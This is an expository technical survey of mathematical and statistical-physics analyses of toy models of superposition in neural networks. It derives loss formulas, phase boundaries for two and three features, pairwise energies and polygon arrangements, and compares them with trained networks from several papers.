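# Mathematical and statistical-physics theories of superposition in toy models

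## The toy model and what it means to solve it

A toy model of superposition is a small artificial neural network that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one and is trained to reconstruct the original. The task is feasible because most of the numbers on the long list are zero for any given input. Researchers study these models to understand why single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to work out what a network computes by inspecting its neurons one at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, with one direction for each property and some overlap between the directions. Nobody has the full list of properties for a real language model, but researchers choose the list for a toy model, so they can check after training which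 properties received a direction and how the directions are arranged.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version of the toy model that most later work adopts. Its evidence came mainly from training small networks and plotting the results. Mathematicians and physicists have since tried to derive those results mathematically.

### The network and its loss

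The input is a vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates, each of which is one feature. A feature is zero with probability $1-p$. Otherwise it is active, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Features are active independently of one another, and an input has $k = pn$ active features on average.

A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, turns the input into a hidden vector $h = Wx$. Column $i$ of this matrix, $w_i$, is the direction of feature $i$, and the hidden vector is the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. The same matrix, transposed, carries the hidden vector back up to $n$ outputs:

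$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. The bias $b$ adds a fixed number to each output before that step. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the expected squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,(x_i - y_i)^2.$$

The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts. Many of the solvable cases set every importance to 1.

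Features affect each other's outputs only through $W^\top W$, the $n$ by $n$ table of inner products between directions, which mathematicians call the Gram matrix. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths and its other entries hold the overlaps. Before the ReLU, output $i$ equals

$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i,$$

and the sum in the middle is the interference. If one rotates all the directions together, the Gram matrix stays the same and so does the loss. What matters is the shape of the arrangement, and a theory of the model is largely a theory of which Gram matrix is best.

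### Three directions in a plane

Take three features and two dimensions. Draw three arrows of length one from the centre of a clock face, pointing at twelve, four and eight. Each pair of arrows makes an angle of 120 degrees and has inner product $-1/2$, so the Gram matrix is

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

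Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, and the bias is zero. The three outputs before the ReLU are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through this case. With two features active at full strength, the outputs are $1/2$, $1/2$ and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their true strength. If all three are active and equally strong, the arrows cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no decoder could tell this input from one with no active features.

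*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrows to represent red, green and blue. A dark red of strength $1/3$ then lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at $2/3$, so the arrangement is useful only if inputs like the salmon are rare.

The bias does nothing in this example because all the overlaps are negative, but it starts to matter with five arrows. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five equal features in two dimensions at $p = 0.05$ and got a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring arrows overlap by about $+0.31$. One active feature therefore produces a weak false signal in each of its neighbours, and the ReLU lets it pass. A slightly negative bias pushes small false signals below zero. It also weakens every genuine activation, and the trained networks compensate with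 somewhat longer arrows. For a feature with no direction, the best bias is positive and equals the feature's average value, $p/2$.

Both the triangle and the pentagon are tight frames, meaning that $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Geometrically, the squared lengths of the arrows' projections onto a line through the centre add up to the same total for every such line, $3/2$ for the triangle and $5/2$ for the pentagon. The triangle is also an equiangular tight frame, since its arrows have unit length and all its overlaps have the same size. The pentagon is not, because its overlaps differ in size, with arrows that are not neighbours overlapping by about $-0.81$. Such shapes recur throughout the theory because the Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be, and unit-length tight frames make the total squared overlap as small as possible.

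### The linear baseline

Take away the ReLU and the problem becomes easy. The best bias absorbs the average of each feature, and what remains depends only on the Gram matrix. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the resulting loss, up to a constant factor, as

$$L \;\propto\; \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2,$$

a formula adapted from the work of Saxe and colleagues (2013), *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. The left-hand sum is the cost of features that lack a full-length direction, and the right-hand sum is the cost of overlap. Overlaps enter squared, so a negative one costs as much as a positive one. Sparsity does not alter the balance between the two sums either, since $p$ appears only in the constant in front.

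With all importances set to 1, the formula gives the triangle of three unit arrows a loss of $3/2$, because the arrows have no missing length but six overlap terms of $1/4$. Two perpendicular arrows, with the third feature dropped, give a loss of 1. Shrinking the triangle until each arrow's squared length is $2/3$ also gives a loss of 1. So in the linear model, an overlapping arrangement can at best match the loss from dropping a feature.

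The general result is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which data vary most and discards the rest. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, describes the output of such a network as a projection of the data onto the leading principal directions. Here the features are independent and equally sparse, so the $m$ most important features get perpendicular unit directions, the others get nothing, and the loss is proportional to the total importance of the features left out. *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) gives the condition for this optimum to be unique, which is a gap between successive singular values at the cut-off. In the toy model, this means feature $m$ must be strictly more important than feature $m+1$. When all features are equally important, every projection onto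 $m$ dimensions has the same loss, which is why the shrunken triangle did as well as dropping a feature. *σ-PCA* (2023) notes that even with a gap, the loss determines $W$ only up to a rotation.

For $n$ equal features of importance 1 the linear loss is

$$L_{\text{linear}} = (n-m)\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right),$$

where the bracket is the variance of one feature. It is a straight line in $m$, as Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, note. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, arrive at the same value, on their scale of activations, for the network with its ReLU restored but only $m$ features stored, at right angles. They also show that for small $p$ this is never the best the ReLU network can do. Storing one more feature opposite an existing one saves an amount of order $p$ and costs an amount of order $p^2$.

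Experimental results match this. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with $n=20$, $m=5$ and importances falling off as $0.7^i$. The linear network kept the five most important features at every sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the data became sparser, it stored extra features, and at first only the less important features shared dimensions.

### Why the ReLU spoils the algebra

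Each output of the full model follows one formula where its argument is positive and is zero everywhere else, and the border between the two depends on $W$, on $b$ and on which features are active. To write down the loss one has to go through the possible sets of active features. There are $2^n$ of them, already more than a million for $n=20$. Collecting the sets by their size $j$ gives

$$L = \sum_{j=0}^{n} p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}\,L_j ,$$

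where $L_j$ adds up the losses from all sets of exactly $j$ active features. $L_0$ is only a penalty on positive biases, and $L_1$ is short enough to write on one line. From $L_2$ onwards every term is an integral over a square, cube or higher-dimensional box that the borders cut into pieces, and the pieces move whenever $W$ moves. No general closed form is known. Even if there were one, someone would still have to minimise it over $mn+n$ parameters, and the landscape is awkward. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent often got stuck in the wrong geometry when the hidden layer had two dimensions, so they fitted each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. A trained network is therefore decent evidence about the optimum but not proof of it.

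Researchers have got round this in several ways. With two or three features, one can list the plausible arrangements and compare their losses. With very sparse data, one can drop the terms after $L_1$. This requires small $k$, which is a stronger condition than small $p$. At $n=20$ and $p=0.01$, about 98 per cent of inputs have at most one active feature. In one of Guo and colleagues' main experiments, $p$ is only 0.005, but $n$ is 10,000, so the typical input has about fifty active features and $L_1$ is irrelevant.

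Symmetry makes the model easier to solve when all features are alike. Cowsik and colleagues assume that the model treats every feature the same way on average, which reduces the whole Gram matrix and bias to three numbers: the common diagonal entry, the common bias, and the typical size of the interference. A very large $n$ also helps, because interference is then a sum of many small contributions. Its distribution approaches a bell curve, so only its mean and variance matter.

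Other authors changed the problem. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the ReLU with squaring and the reconstruction task with predicting a single number, which gives an exact formula for the expected loss. Ivanitskiy and colleagues kept the ReLU but obtained theorems by restricting features to the values 0 and 1 and requiring only support recovery, which means correctly identifying the active features.

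Solving the toy model can mean finding the true minimum of the loss, finding the minimum among a chosen set of arrangements, deriving a formula that becomes accurate as $n$ grows, or proving that some choice of $W$ and $b$ succeeds. These results differ considerably in strength; for example, a claim about what the best network does needs more support than a claim about what some network can do.

### Limits and transitions

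The thermodynamic limit, a term from statistical physics, means that $n$ and $m$ grow without bound at a fixed ratio. Random differences between features then average out, and averages become exact. The replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets, also works in a limit of this kind. How large $n$ and $m$ must be for the limit to be a good approximation is an empirical question. Cowsik and colleagues found clear differences between features in some of their trained networks at $n=128$, but nearly identical interference for every feature at $n=8192$. Guo and colleagues use a variant in which $k$ and $m$ are both large but much smaller than $n$.

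An order parameter is a single number that summarises the state of a large system and whose behaviour changes at a transition. Guo and colleagues use the fraction of features whose vectors have appreciable length.

A transition is discontinuous, or first-order, if the best solution jumps from one kind to another, as when a pentagon is replaced by two pairs of opposite arrows. It is continuous if the order parameter doesn't jump but the way it varies changes suddenly. Physicists usually reserve the word "transition" for infinite systems. Elhage and colleagues explicitly mean any discontinuous change, and they find one with just two features. Their usage is legitimate because the lowest loss is the lower of two curves, one for each kind of solution, and it has a corner wherever the curves cross, whatever the size of the system.

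### One notation for several papers

The common symbols are $n$ for the number of features, $m$ for width, $p$ for firing probability and $k=pn$ for the average number of active features. Active values commonly lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is summed over features. The papers differ on nearly all of these conventions. For example, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses active values from 0 to 2 and stores $W$ transposed, with features as rows.

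| Work | Features | Width | Sparsity | Active values | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | $n$ | $m$ | $S = 1-p$ | 0 to 1 | summed, weighted by importance |
| Cowsik and colleagues | $n_s$ | $n_d$ | $p$ | 0 to 1 | summed, then per feature |
| Liu and colleagues | $n$ | $m$ | $E = k$ | 0 to 2 | summed |
| Guo and colleagues | $n$ | $m$ | $\bar E = k$ | 0 to 2 | divided by $n$ |
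| Scherlis and colleagues | $p$ or $N$ | $d$ or $D$ | through the kurtosis, $k$ | mean 0, variance 1 | squared error of one number |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | $n$ | $d$ | $p$, or at most $k$ active | 0 or 1 | support recovery |
| Shi and colleagues | $d$ | $m$ | $p$ | varies | share of variance explained |

The most misleading symbols are in the row for Scherlis and colleagues, where $p$ is the number of features and $k$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which grows as features get sparser. Cowsik and colleagues let the compressing and decompressing matrices differ, so their $W$ is the product of the two and corresponds to the Gram matrix.

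Changing the inputs from a 0-to-2 scale to a 0-to-1 scale doesn't change the best $W$ or the location of any transition. ReLU commutes with scaling by a positive number, so halving every input and every bias halves every output and divides the squared error by four. An ignored feature adds $4p/3 - p^2$ to the loss on the 0-to-2 scale of Guo and colleagues, and $p/3 - p^2/4$ on the common 0-to-1 scale.

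## Two features in one dimension, solved exactly

With two features and one hidden dimension, $W$ is a pair of numbers $(w_1, w_2)$, and every loss is an integral over at most a unit square. Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 have importance $I \le 1$. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers two ways of using the single dimension. The network can keep feature 1 and drop feature 2 ($W=(1,0)$), or it can store the two in opposite directions ($W=(1,-1)$). A third option, $W=(0,1)$, matters only when feature 2 is the more important one. The loss formulas are in a notebook rather than in the paper, but they take only a few lines to derive.

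### The two losses

In the first case, an opposite pair with both biases at zero, the hidden layer holds the single number $x_1-x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, its output is exact and the ReLU sets the other to zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. If $x_1$ is the larger, output 1 is $x_1-x_2$ and output 2 is zero, so both are too low by $x_2$. By symmetry, both outputs are always too low by the smaller of the two values.

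The smaller of two independent uniform numbers has density $2(1-u)$, so its mean square is

$$\int_0^1 u^2\cdot 2(1-u)\,du = \frac23-\frac12=\frac16 .$$

Feature 1's error counts once and feature 2's counts $I$ times, which gives

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}.$$

Now drop feature 2. Feature 1 comes through perfectly, and output 2 is a constant $c$ whatever the input. The best constant is again the feature's average, $p/2$, which leaves its variance as the error:

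$$L_{\text{drop}} = I\left(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

Without a bias the constant has to be zero, and the loss is $Ip/3$.

### Where the losses cross

The pair's loss is of order $p^2$ and the loss from dropping a feature is of order $p$, so the pair wins when the data are sparse enough. Setting the two losses equal, dividing by $p$ and multiplying by 12 gives $2p(1+I)=4I-3Ip$, so the boundary is

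$$p=\frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

Without a bias the condition is $p(1+I)/6=I/3$, and the boundary is $p=2I/(1+I)$.

For equally important features, a network with a bias should switch to the pair once $p$ falls below $4/7$, about 0.57. Without a bias, the pair is better for every $p$ below 1. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the boundary is $p=0.16$ with a bias and $p=2/11$, about 0.18, without one. For very small $I$, both formulas give roughly $p=2I$, because the constant output then helps little.

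The best loss has a corner at the boundary, which Elhage and colleagues take as the sign of a first-order change. At $I=1$ and $p=4/7$, both arrangements have a loss of $16/147$. As $p$ increases past this point, the slope of the best loss with respect to $p$ drops from $8/21$ to $1/21$, and $w_2$ jumps from $-1$ to $0$.

Comparing two fixed choices of $W$ will always produce a jump, because no other weights are considered. If some intermediate $W$ did better than both, the best weights might instead change gradually from one arrangement to the other. To find out whether they do, we have to let the weights vary.

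### Letting the weights vary

Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the expected loss exactly for all $w_1$ and $w_2$, leaving out the biases, in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*. He treated the chance of a zero as a spike in the distribution and handled the ReLU by integrating only over inputs that make its argument positive. Gerraty's *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (2023) gives the formulas for equal importances and classifies the critical points.

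One of the minima is an opposite pair $(a,-a)$ with slightly longer arrows:

$$a^2=\frac{8-5p}{8-6p}.$$

Longer arrows help because the stronger feature's output is too low whenever both features are active. At $p=4/7$ the best squared length is $9/8$, and the improvement is small, about 3 per cent of the loss. In general the loss falls from $p^2/3$ to

$$\frac{p^2}{3}-\frac{p^3}{24(4-3p)}.$$

The other minimum is $W=(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$, which was not among the original candidates. Both features point the same way, and each output is the average of the two inputs. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" solution and found it where both features are important and the data are not very sparse. Its loss is half the mean squared difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which equals the variance of one feature, $p/3-p^2/4$. Dropping feature 2 and outputting the best constant in its place gives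 the same loss. So at equal importance, the competing solutions in the networks with and without biases have the same loss, though they arrange the features differently.

This is why the exact crossover is so close to the simple one. Gerraty finds it at $p=(40-4\sqrt{14})/43$, about 0.582, compared with 0.571 for the fixed candidates, and the whole difference comes from lengthening the pair's arrows. Gerraty also shows that both solutions are local minima at every sparsity, so the best $W$ jumps from one to the other as $p$ passes 0.582.

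The best solution still jumps from opposite-sign to equal-sign weights when the importances differ. A smooth change would require a minimum where one weight is zero, say $W=(1,0)$, but without biases that point is never a minimum. Raising $w_2$ slightly above zero lowers the loss at the rate $Ip^2/2$, because output 2 is then positive when both features are active, and the penalties are only of order $w_2^2$.

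If feature 2 matters very little, one can also see how far it jumps. Put $W=(1,-t)$ and let $p$ and $I$ both be small, with a fixed ratio. To leading order,

$$L\approx \frac{Ip}{3}(1-t^2)^2+p^2\left(\frac{t^2}{3}-\frac{t^3}{6}\right).$$

The first part is the shortfall in feature 2 when it is active alone, and the second is the error in feature 1 when both are active. Biases contribute only at higher order. As $p$ falls, the best $t$ stays at zero until $p=(8-4\sqrt2)I$, about $2.34I$, then jumps to $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.59, and rises smoothly toward 1 as the data get sparser. With only the fixed candidates, the jump occurs at $2I$ and goes all the way to 1. McGrath likewise reports that some minima differ in size from the fixed candidates and move continuously with sparsity, while the change between the opposite pair and the confused solution looks discontinuous.

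At equal importance, a small positive bias on both outputs of the unit-length pair lowers its loss, at an initial rate of $2p^2/3$, because the stronger feature's output is too low when both features are active. The competing solution can improve too. In the linear network every direction does equally well at $I=1$, and for directions between $(1,0)$ and $(1/\sqrt2,1/\sqrt2)$ the ReLU removes some negative outputs that the linear network would get wrong. So neither 0.571 nor 0.582 is the exact boundary of the full model, though both are probably close to it.

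Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived a closed formula for the loss with weights and biases both free. It holds for any number of features and dimensions, provided that each input has exactly one active feature. With two features in one dimension, there is no boundary for these inputs, because the opposite pair has zero loss for every $I$.

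### The trained networks

Elhage and colleagues drew the corresponding diagram from trained networks, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the firing probability from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. When feature 2 is more important, the alternative to the pair is to drop feature 1, and the boundary becomes $p=4/(5+2I)$. The calculation therefore predicts that the pair's region is symmetric on a logarithmic importance axis, with a boundary that peaks at $p=4/7$ in the middle and falls to $p=0.16$ at both ends.

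The trained networks showed the same three outcomes, with sharp changes between them, but the picture was blurry around the point where the three regions meet. McGrath attributes the blur to minima that move smoothly with sparsity. Averaging probably contributes too, since networks trained with the same settings can end up in different minima, and averaging a pair with a confused solution gives a result that matches neither.

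The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the comparison without biases and also finds that the theoretical and trained diagrams are close but not identical. It then adds a penalty $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ on large weights, which is twice as large for the pair as for a single stored feature. For equal importances, the pair beats one stored feature only where $p(1-p)/3$ exceeds $\lambda$. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most $1/4$, a $\lambda$ above $1/12$ rules out the pair at every sparsity. If $p$ is below $3\lambda$, it is best to store nothing. The post's trained networks followed this pattern, storing one feature or none as the penalty grew. The boundary at $4/7$ therefore shouldn't be applied to networks trained with a weight penalty, which is common in ordinary training.

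Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the diagrams and commented that they look quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. In the squared-activation model of Scherlis and colleagues, for example, a feature's share of a dimension varies continuously with its importance.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features and two dimensions. They compared four arrangements while varying the importance $I$ of one "extra" feature and keeping the other two at 1. The formulas above give the loss of each arrangement if the arrows have unit length and any dropped feature is replaced by the best constant.

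| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | $I(p/3-p^2/4)$ |
| Drop one of the other two | $p/3-p^2/4$ |
| Pair the extra feature with one of the others | $p^2(1+I)/6$ |
| Pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension | $p^2/3$ |

When $I$ is below 1, the extra feature is either dropped or paired, and the boundary is again $p=4I/(2+5I)$. When $I$ is above 1, the extra feature always gets its own dimension. The other two features, which are equally important, then repeat the smaller problem of two features in one dimension, and they switch from a pair to a single stored feature at $p=4/7$. The paper's diagrams again show abrupt changes between strategies.

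The list leaves out the triangle of three arrows at 120 degrees, which is exact when one feature is active. At equal importance and small $p$, the triangle has a higher expected loss than an opposite pair plus a dedicated dimension. Suppose two features are active, with strengths $u > v$. The triangle's output is too low by $v/2$ for the stronger feature and by the smaller of $v$ and $u/2$ for the weaker one. The mean squares of these errors are $1/24$ and $1/12$, for a total of $1/8$. There are three possible pairs of active features, so the triangle's expected loss is about $3p^2/8$, compared with $p^2/3$ for the opposite pair plus a dedicated dimension. Tuning lengths and biases changes these figures only at order $p^3$ or higher.

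Omitting the triangle therefore does not make the diagram wrong at equal importance and high sparsity. However, this result conflicts with a remark elsewhere in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the equilateral triangle is the optimal strategy for three equally important, equally sparse features. Both the triangle and the opposite pair reconstruct inputs with one active feature perfectly, but the opposite pair does better on inputs with two.

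### Several experts instead of one network

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, recomputed these diagrams for a mixture of experts, in which a router sent each input to one of several small networks (the experts), each with its own weights and biases. The experiments covered two and three features in one dimension, and three features in two. For each combination of sparsity and importance, the researchers trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

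With a single expert, which is the ordinary toy model, all three set-ups showed a clear phase change. With two or more experts, the sharp boundaries mostly became gradual. In the two-feature case, the ordinary network left out the last feature when the data were dense, whereas the mixture kept much more of it.

The hand calculation suggests why. A single network must use the same $W$ for inputs with one active feature and for inputs with two, and the boundary comes from that conflict. A router can send the two kinds of input to different experts. An expert that receives only inputs with both features active can use the confused solution, which has a mean squared error of $1/12$ on them at equal importance, compared with $1/3$ for the opposite pair. Other experts can reproduce the inputs with one active feature exactly. Chaudhari and colleagues found this split in a model with two features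 and three experts, where one expert handled feature 1 alone, one handled feature 2 alone and one handled both together. That model had a loss of 0.025. An identical model that started from different weights sent every input to one expert and had a loss of 0.08.

The evidence that the change is continuous is weaker than the evidence that the router alters it. The researchers judged continuity from coloured grids of trained models, and they added a loss term that pushes the router to use all experts evenly. They also report that mixtures train less stably than single networks. In some of the three-feature experiments, with $p$ between roughly 0.3 and 0.5, neighbouring points gave a mix of ignored, shared and dedicated features. A discontinuous change could produce a similar pattern if training often missed the best solution.

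## A few very sparse features and their pairwise energies

Listing the candidate arrangements and comparing their losses works for two or three features, but the list soon gets long as features are added. Another approach works when the data are very sparse, because nearly all of the loss then comes from $L_1$. With zero biases, this term depends only on the lengths of the directions and the overlaps between pairs of them. Finding the best network then resembles finding the lowest-energy arrangement of particles that repel each other.

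### The loss in powers of p

Set every importance to 1 and, for now, every bias to zero. An input with no active features then gives no output and no error, so $L_0=0$. Expanding the factors of $1-p$ in the sum over active sets gives

$$L = p\,L_1 + p^2\big[L_2-(n-1)L_1\big] + O(p^3).$$

To find $L_1$, switch on feature $i$ alone, with strength $u$. Its own output is $\|w_i\|^2u$, which misses the target by $(1-\|w_i\|^2)u$. Output $j$ should be zero but receives $(w_i\cdot w_j)u$, and the ReLU lets this through only if the overlap is positive. The average of $u^2$ is $1/3$, so $L_1=E/3$ with

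$$E=\sum_i(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

This is the linear model's formula, except that negative overlaps now add nothing to $E$. The second sum counts each pair of features twice, once for each member being active. A feature with no direction adds exactly 1 to $E$, a convenient unit for what follows.

### Arrangements with no first-order loss

$E$ is zero when every direction has unit length and no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Opposite pairs along $m$ perpendicular axes achieve this with $2m$ features. This is the maximum, because at most $2m$ nonzero vectors in $m$ dimensions can have no positive inner products with one another (a classical result in geometry). Biases can't raise this maximum, because a negative bias zeroes the output for its own feature whenever that feature is weakly active, and a positive bias produces output when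 nothing is active.

With exactly $2m$ features, the opposite pairs are the only solution, but with fewer there is usually more than one. For example, three unit vectors in a plane have zero energy as long as all three angles between them are at least 90 degrees, so the first-order term is the same for the equilateral triangle and for an opposite pair with a third vector at right angles.

The second-order term can. In general it requires

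$$L_2=\sum_{i<j}\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\Big[e_i^2+e_j^2+\sum_{l\neq i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_l\cdot w_i\,u+w_l\cdot w_j\,v)^2\Big]du\,dv,$$

where features $i$ and $j$ are active with strengths $u$ and $v$, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the errors in their own outputs. If $E=0$, the inner sum vanishes. Write $-c$ for the overlap between the two active features. Feature $i$'s output is then too low by the smaller of $u$ and $cv$, whose mean square is $c^2/3-c^3/6$. Feature $j$ has the same error on average, so the loss is

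$$L\approx\frac{p^2}{3}\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}^2\,(2-c_{ij}).$$

An opposite pair contributes 1 to this sum and a perpendicular pair contributes 0. Two arrows at 120 degrees contribute $3/8$, so the triangle's three pairs total $9/8$. The opposite pair's total is lower by the margin found earlier.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions. For $m+1$ equal features in $m$ dimensions, the symmetrical arrangement is a regular simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron and has every overlap equal to $-1/m$. Its pairwise energies sum to $1+(m-1)/(2m^2)$. Placing two features opposite each other and every other feature on its own axis gives a sum of 1, so for very sparse data the simplex is slightly worse in every dimension above one.

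The second-order term also matters when $E$ is nonzero and $k$ is not small. Inputs with two active features are $(n-1)p/(2(1-p))$ times as common as inputs with one. For five features at $p=0.05$, this ratio is about a tenth, so the pairwise energy is fairly accurate. Elhage and colleagues found most of their geometric shapes in networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, where the pairwise energy is accurate only if $p$ is well below $1/400$.

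### The comparison with repelling charges

*Toy Models of Superposition* compares the first-order term to the Thomson problem, which asks how identical electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere. J. J. Thomson posed it in connection with the structure of the atom (*Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles*, 2026). The energy is the sum of the reciprocal distances between all pairs of charges. The toy model has a similar form if one fixes the biases at zero, gives a chosen number of features unit length and drops the rest. The first sum in $E$ is then constant, leaving only a repulsion between points on a sphere in $m$ dimensions.

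Part of the evidence for the comparison is a shape called the square antiprism, made of two parallel squares with one turned by 45 degrees. Eight charges on an ordinary sphere prefer it to the more familiar cube, and Elhage and colleagues found signs of it in trained networks. The pairwise energy has the same preference. For eight features in three dimensions at zero bias, with lengths (and the antiprism's height) chosen to minimise $E$, the values are:

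| Arrangement of eight features | $E$ |
|---|---|
| Square antiprism | 1.63 |
| Pentagon with an opposite pair at right angles to it, one feature dropped | 1.80 |
| Cube | 2.00 |
| Three opposite pairs, two features dropped | 2.00 |

The analogy is limited because charges repel at every distance, whereas two features stop interacting once they are 90 degrees apart. Four charges on a sphere form a regular tetrahedron, but four features in three dimensions have infinitely many zero-energy arrangements, including the tetrahedron.

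The energies also differ at close range. Two charges can't sit at the same point, because their energy would be infinite. Two features can share a direction at a finite cost. If their squared lengths are $s$ and $t$, their joint contribution is

$$(1-s)^2+(1-t)^2+2st=(1-s-t)^2+1,$$

which is what a single feature of squared length $s+t$ and a dropped feature would cost together. Their overlaps with other features add up to the same total too, so at zero bias the first-order loss can't distinguish two features that share a direction from one stored and one dropped.

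A feature's vector can shrink or vanish, whereas in the Thomson problem the number of charges is fixed and they all stay on the sphere. Charges confined to a circle form a regular polygon however many there are, but features in a plane do not always do so.

In any case, the Thomson problem would provide few theorems. *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations* (2026) notes that mathematicians have proved the global minimum for only a few small numbers of charges, and the number of local minima appears to grow exponentially with the number of charges.

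Many trained networks also split their features into small groups in perpendicular subspaces, such as a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair along a separate axis. Features in different groups don't interfere. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if a network uses the full capacity of its hidden layer, its features divide into perpendicular subspaces and form a tight frame within each. The paper bases the full-capacity condition on observation. Shi and colleagues attribute an observed shape to both the training objective and the data, since correlated features can form clusters and cycles instead of these polytopes.

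### Polygons in the plane

With two dimensions the energies are easy to work out by hand. Put $k$ arrows of squared length $a$ at the corners of a regular polygon, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared cosines between one arrow and all the others less than 90 degrees away. Then

$$E=k\big[(1-a)^2+a^2S\big],$$

which is smallest at $a=1/(1+S)$, where it equals $kS/(1+S)$.

In a pentagon, each arrow has two neighbours at 72 degrees, so $S=2\cos^2 72^\circ\approx0.19$. The best squared length is about 0.84, and the energy is 0.80. This is lower than the energy of a square with the fifth feature dropped, which is 1. In a hexagon, the neighbours are at 60 degrees, which gives $S=1/2$ and an energy of 2.00. A pentagon with the sixth feature dropped has a lower energy, $0.80+1=1.80$. A square with two features dropped has the same energy as the hexagon.

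Other shapes can't improve much on the pentagon. $E$ depends only on the features' total squared length and how it is spread over the directions of the plane. For a given spread, the best total gives $E=n-1/Q$, where $Q$ is the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)^2$ over the angle $\theta$ between two directions drawn independently from that spread. Expanding $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)^2$ in a Fourier series shows that $Q$ is at least $1/2-5/(6\pi)\approx0.235$, so $E$ can't fall below about $n-4.26$ for any number or arrangement of features. A pentagon with the remaining features dropped already gives $n-4.20$.

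The energy also explains an experiment in which Elhage and colleagues made one of five features rarer than the others. The pentagon first distorted and then collapsed into a square of two opposite pairs, with the rare feature at zero. If the rare feature fires at $r$ times the rate of the others, dropping it adds only $r$ to the energy, but a positive overlap between it and another feature causes an error when either is active. Starting from the square, giving the rare feature a small squared length $s$ lowers the energy by $2rs$ and raises it by $(1+r)s$, whatever the feature's direction. For $r<1$ the energy therefore rises, so the square is a local minimum and the best arrangement must jump to it from the distorted pentagon. Elhage and colleagues confirmed the jump by following the losses of the two geometries until they crossed.

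### How negative biases change the ranking

The calculation at zero bias gives the pentagon arrows shorter than 1, unlike the trained pentagons, which have negative biases. Suppose a feature's output has bias $-\beta$ and a positive overlap $g$ with the active feature. The false signal is now $\mathrm{ReLU}(gu-\beta)$, and for $\beta<g$ its mean square is

$$\frac{(g-\beta)^3}{3g}$$

instead of $g^2/3$. A bias that cancels half the overlap therefore removes seven eighths of the cost. The price is that the feature's own output is zero whenever its strength is below $\beta/\|w\|^2$.

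Chen and colleagues add up these terms in their closed formula for inputs with exactly one active feature. They then solve for the lengths and biases at which a regular polygon is a critical point, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. The following comparison shows their results and the zero-bias values in units of $E$.

| Corners | $E$ at zero bias | $E$ with bias | Arrow length with bias | Bias |
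|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.17 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 1.32 | −0.62 |
| 7 | 3.06 | 1.75 | 1.45 | −0.97 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 2.77 | 1.55 | −1.29 |

For six features the ranking reverses. The hexagon has an energy of 0.87, compared with 1.24 for a pentagon with one feature dropped. The hexagon's energy is lower because it outputs zero for any feature active at less than about 0.35 of full strength, whereas the pentagon's cut-off is about 0.21.

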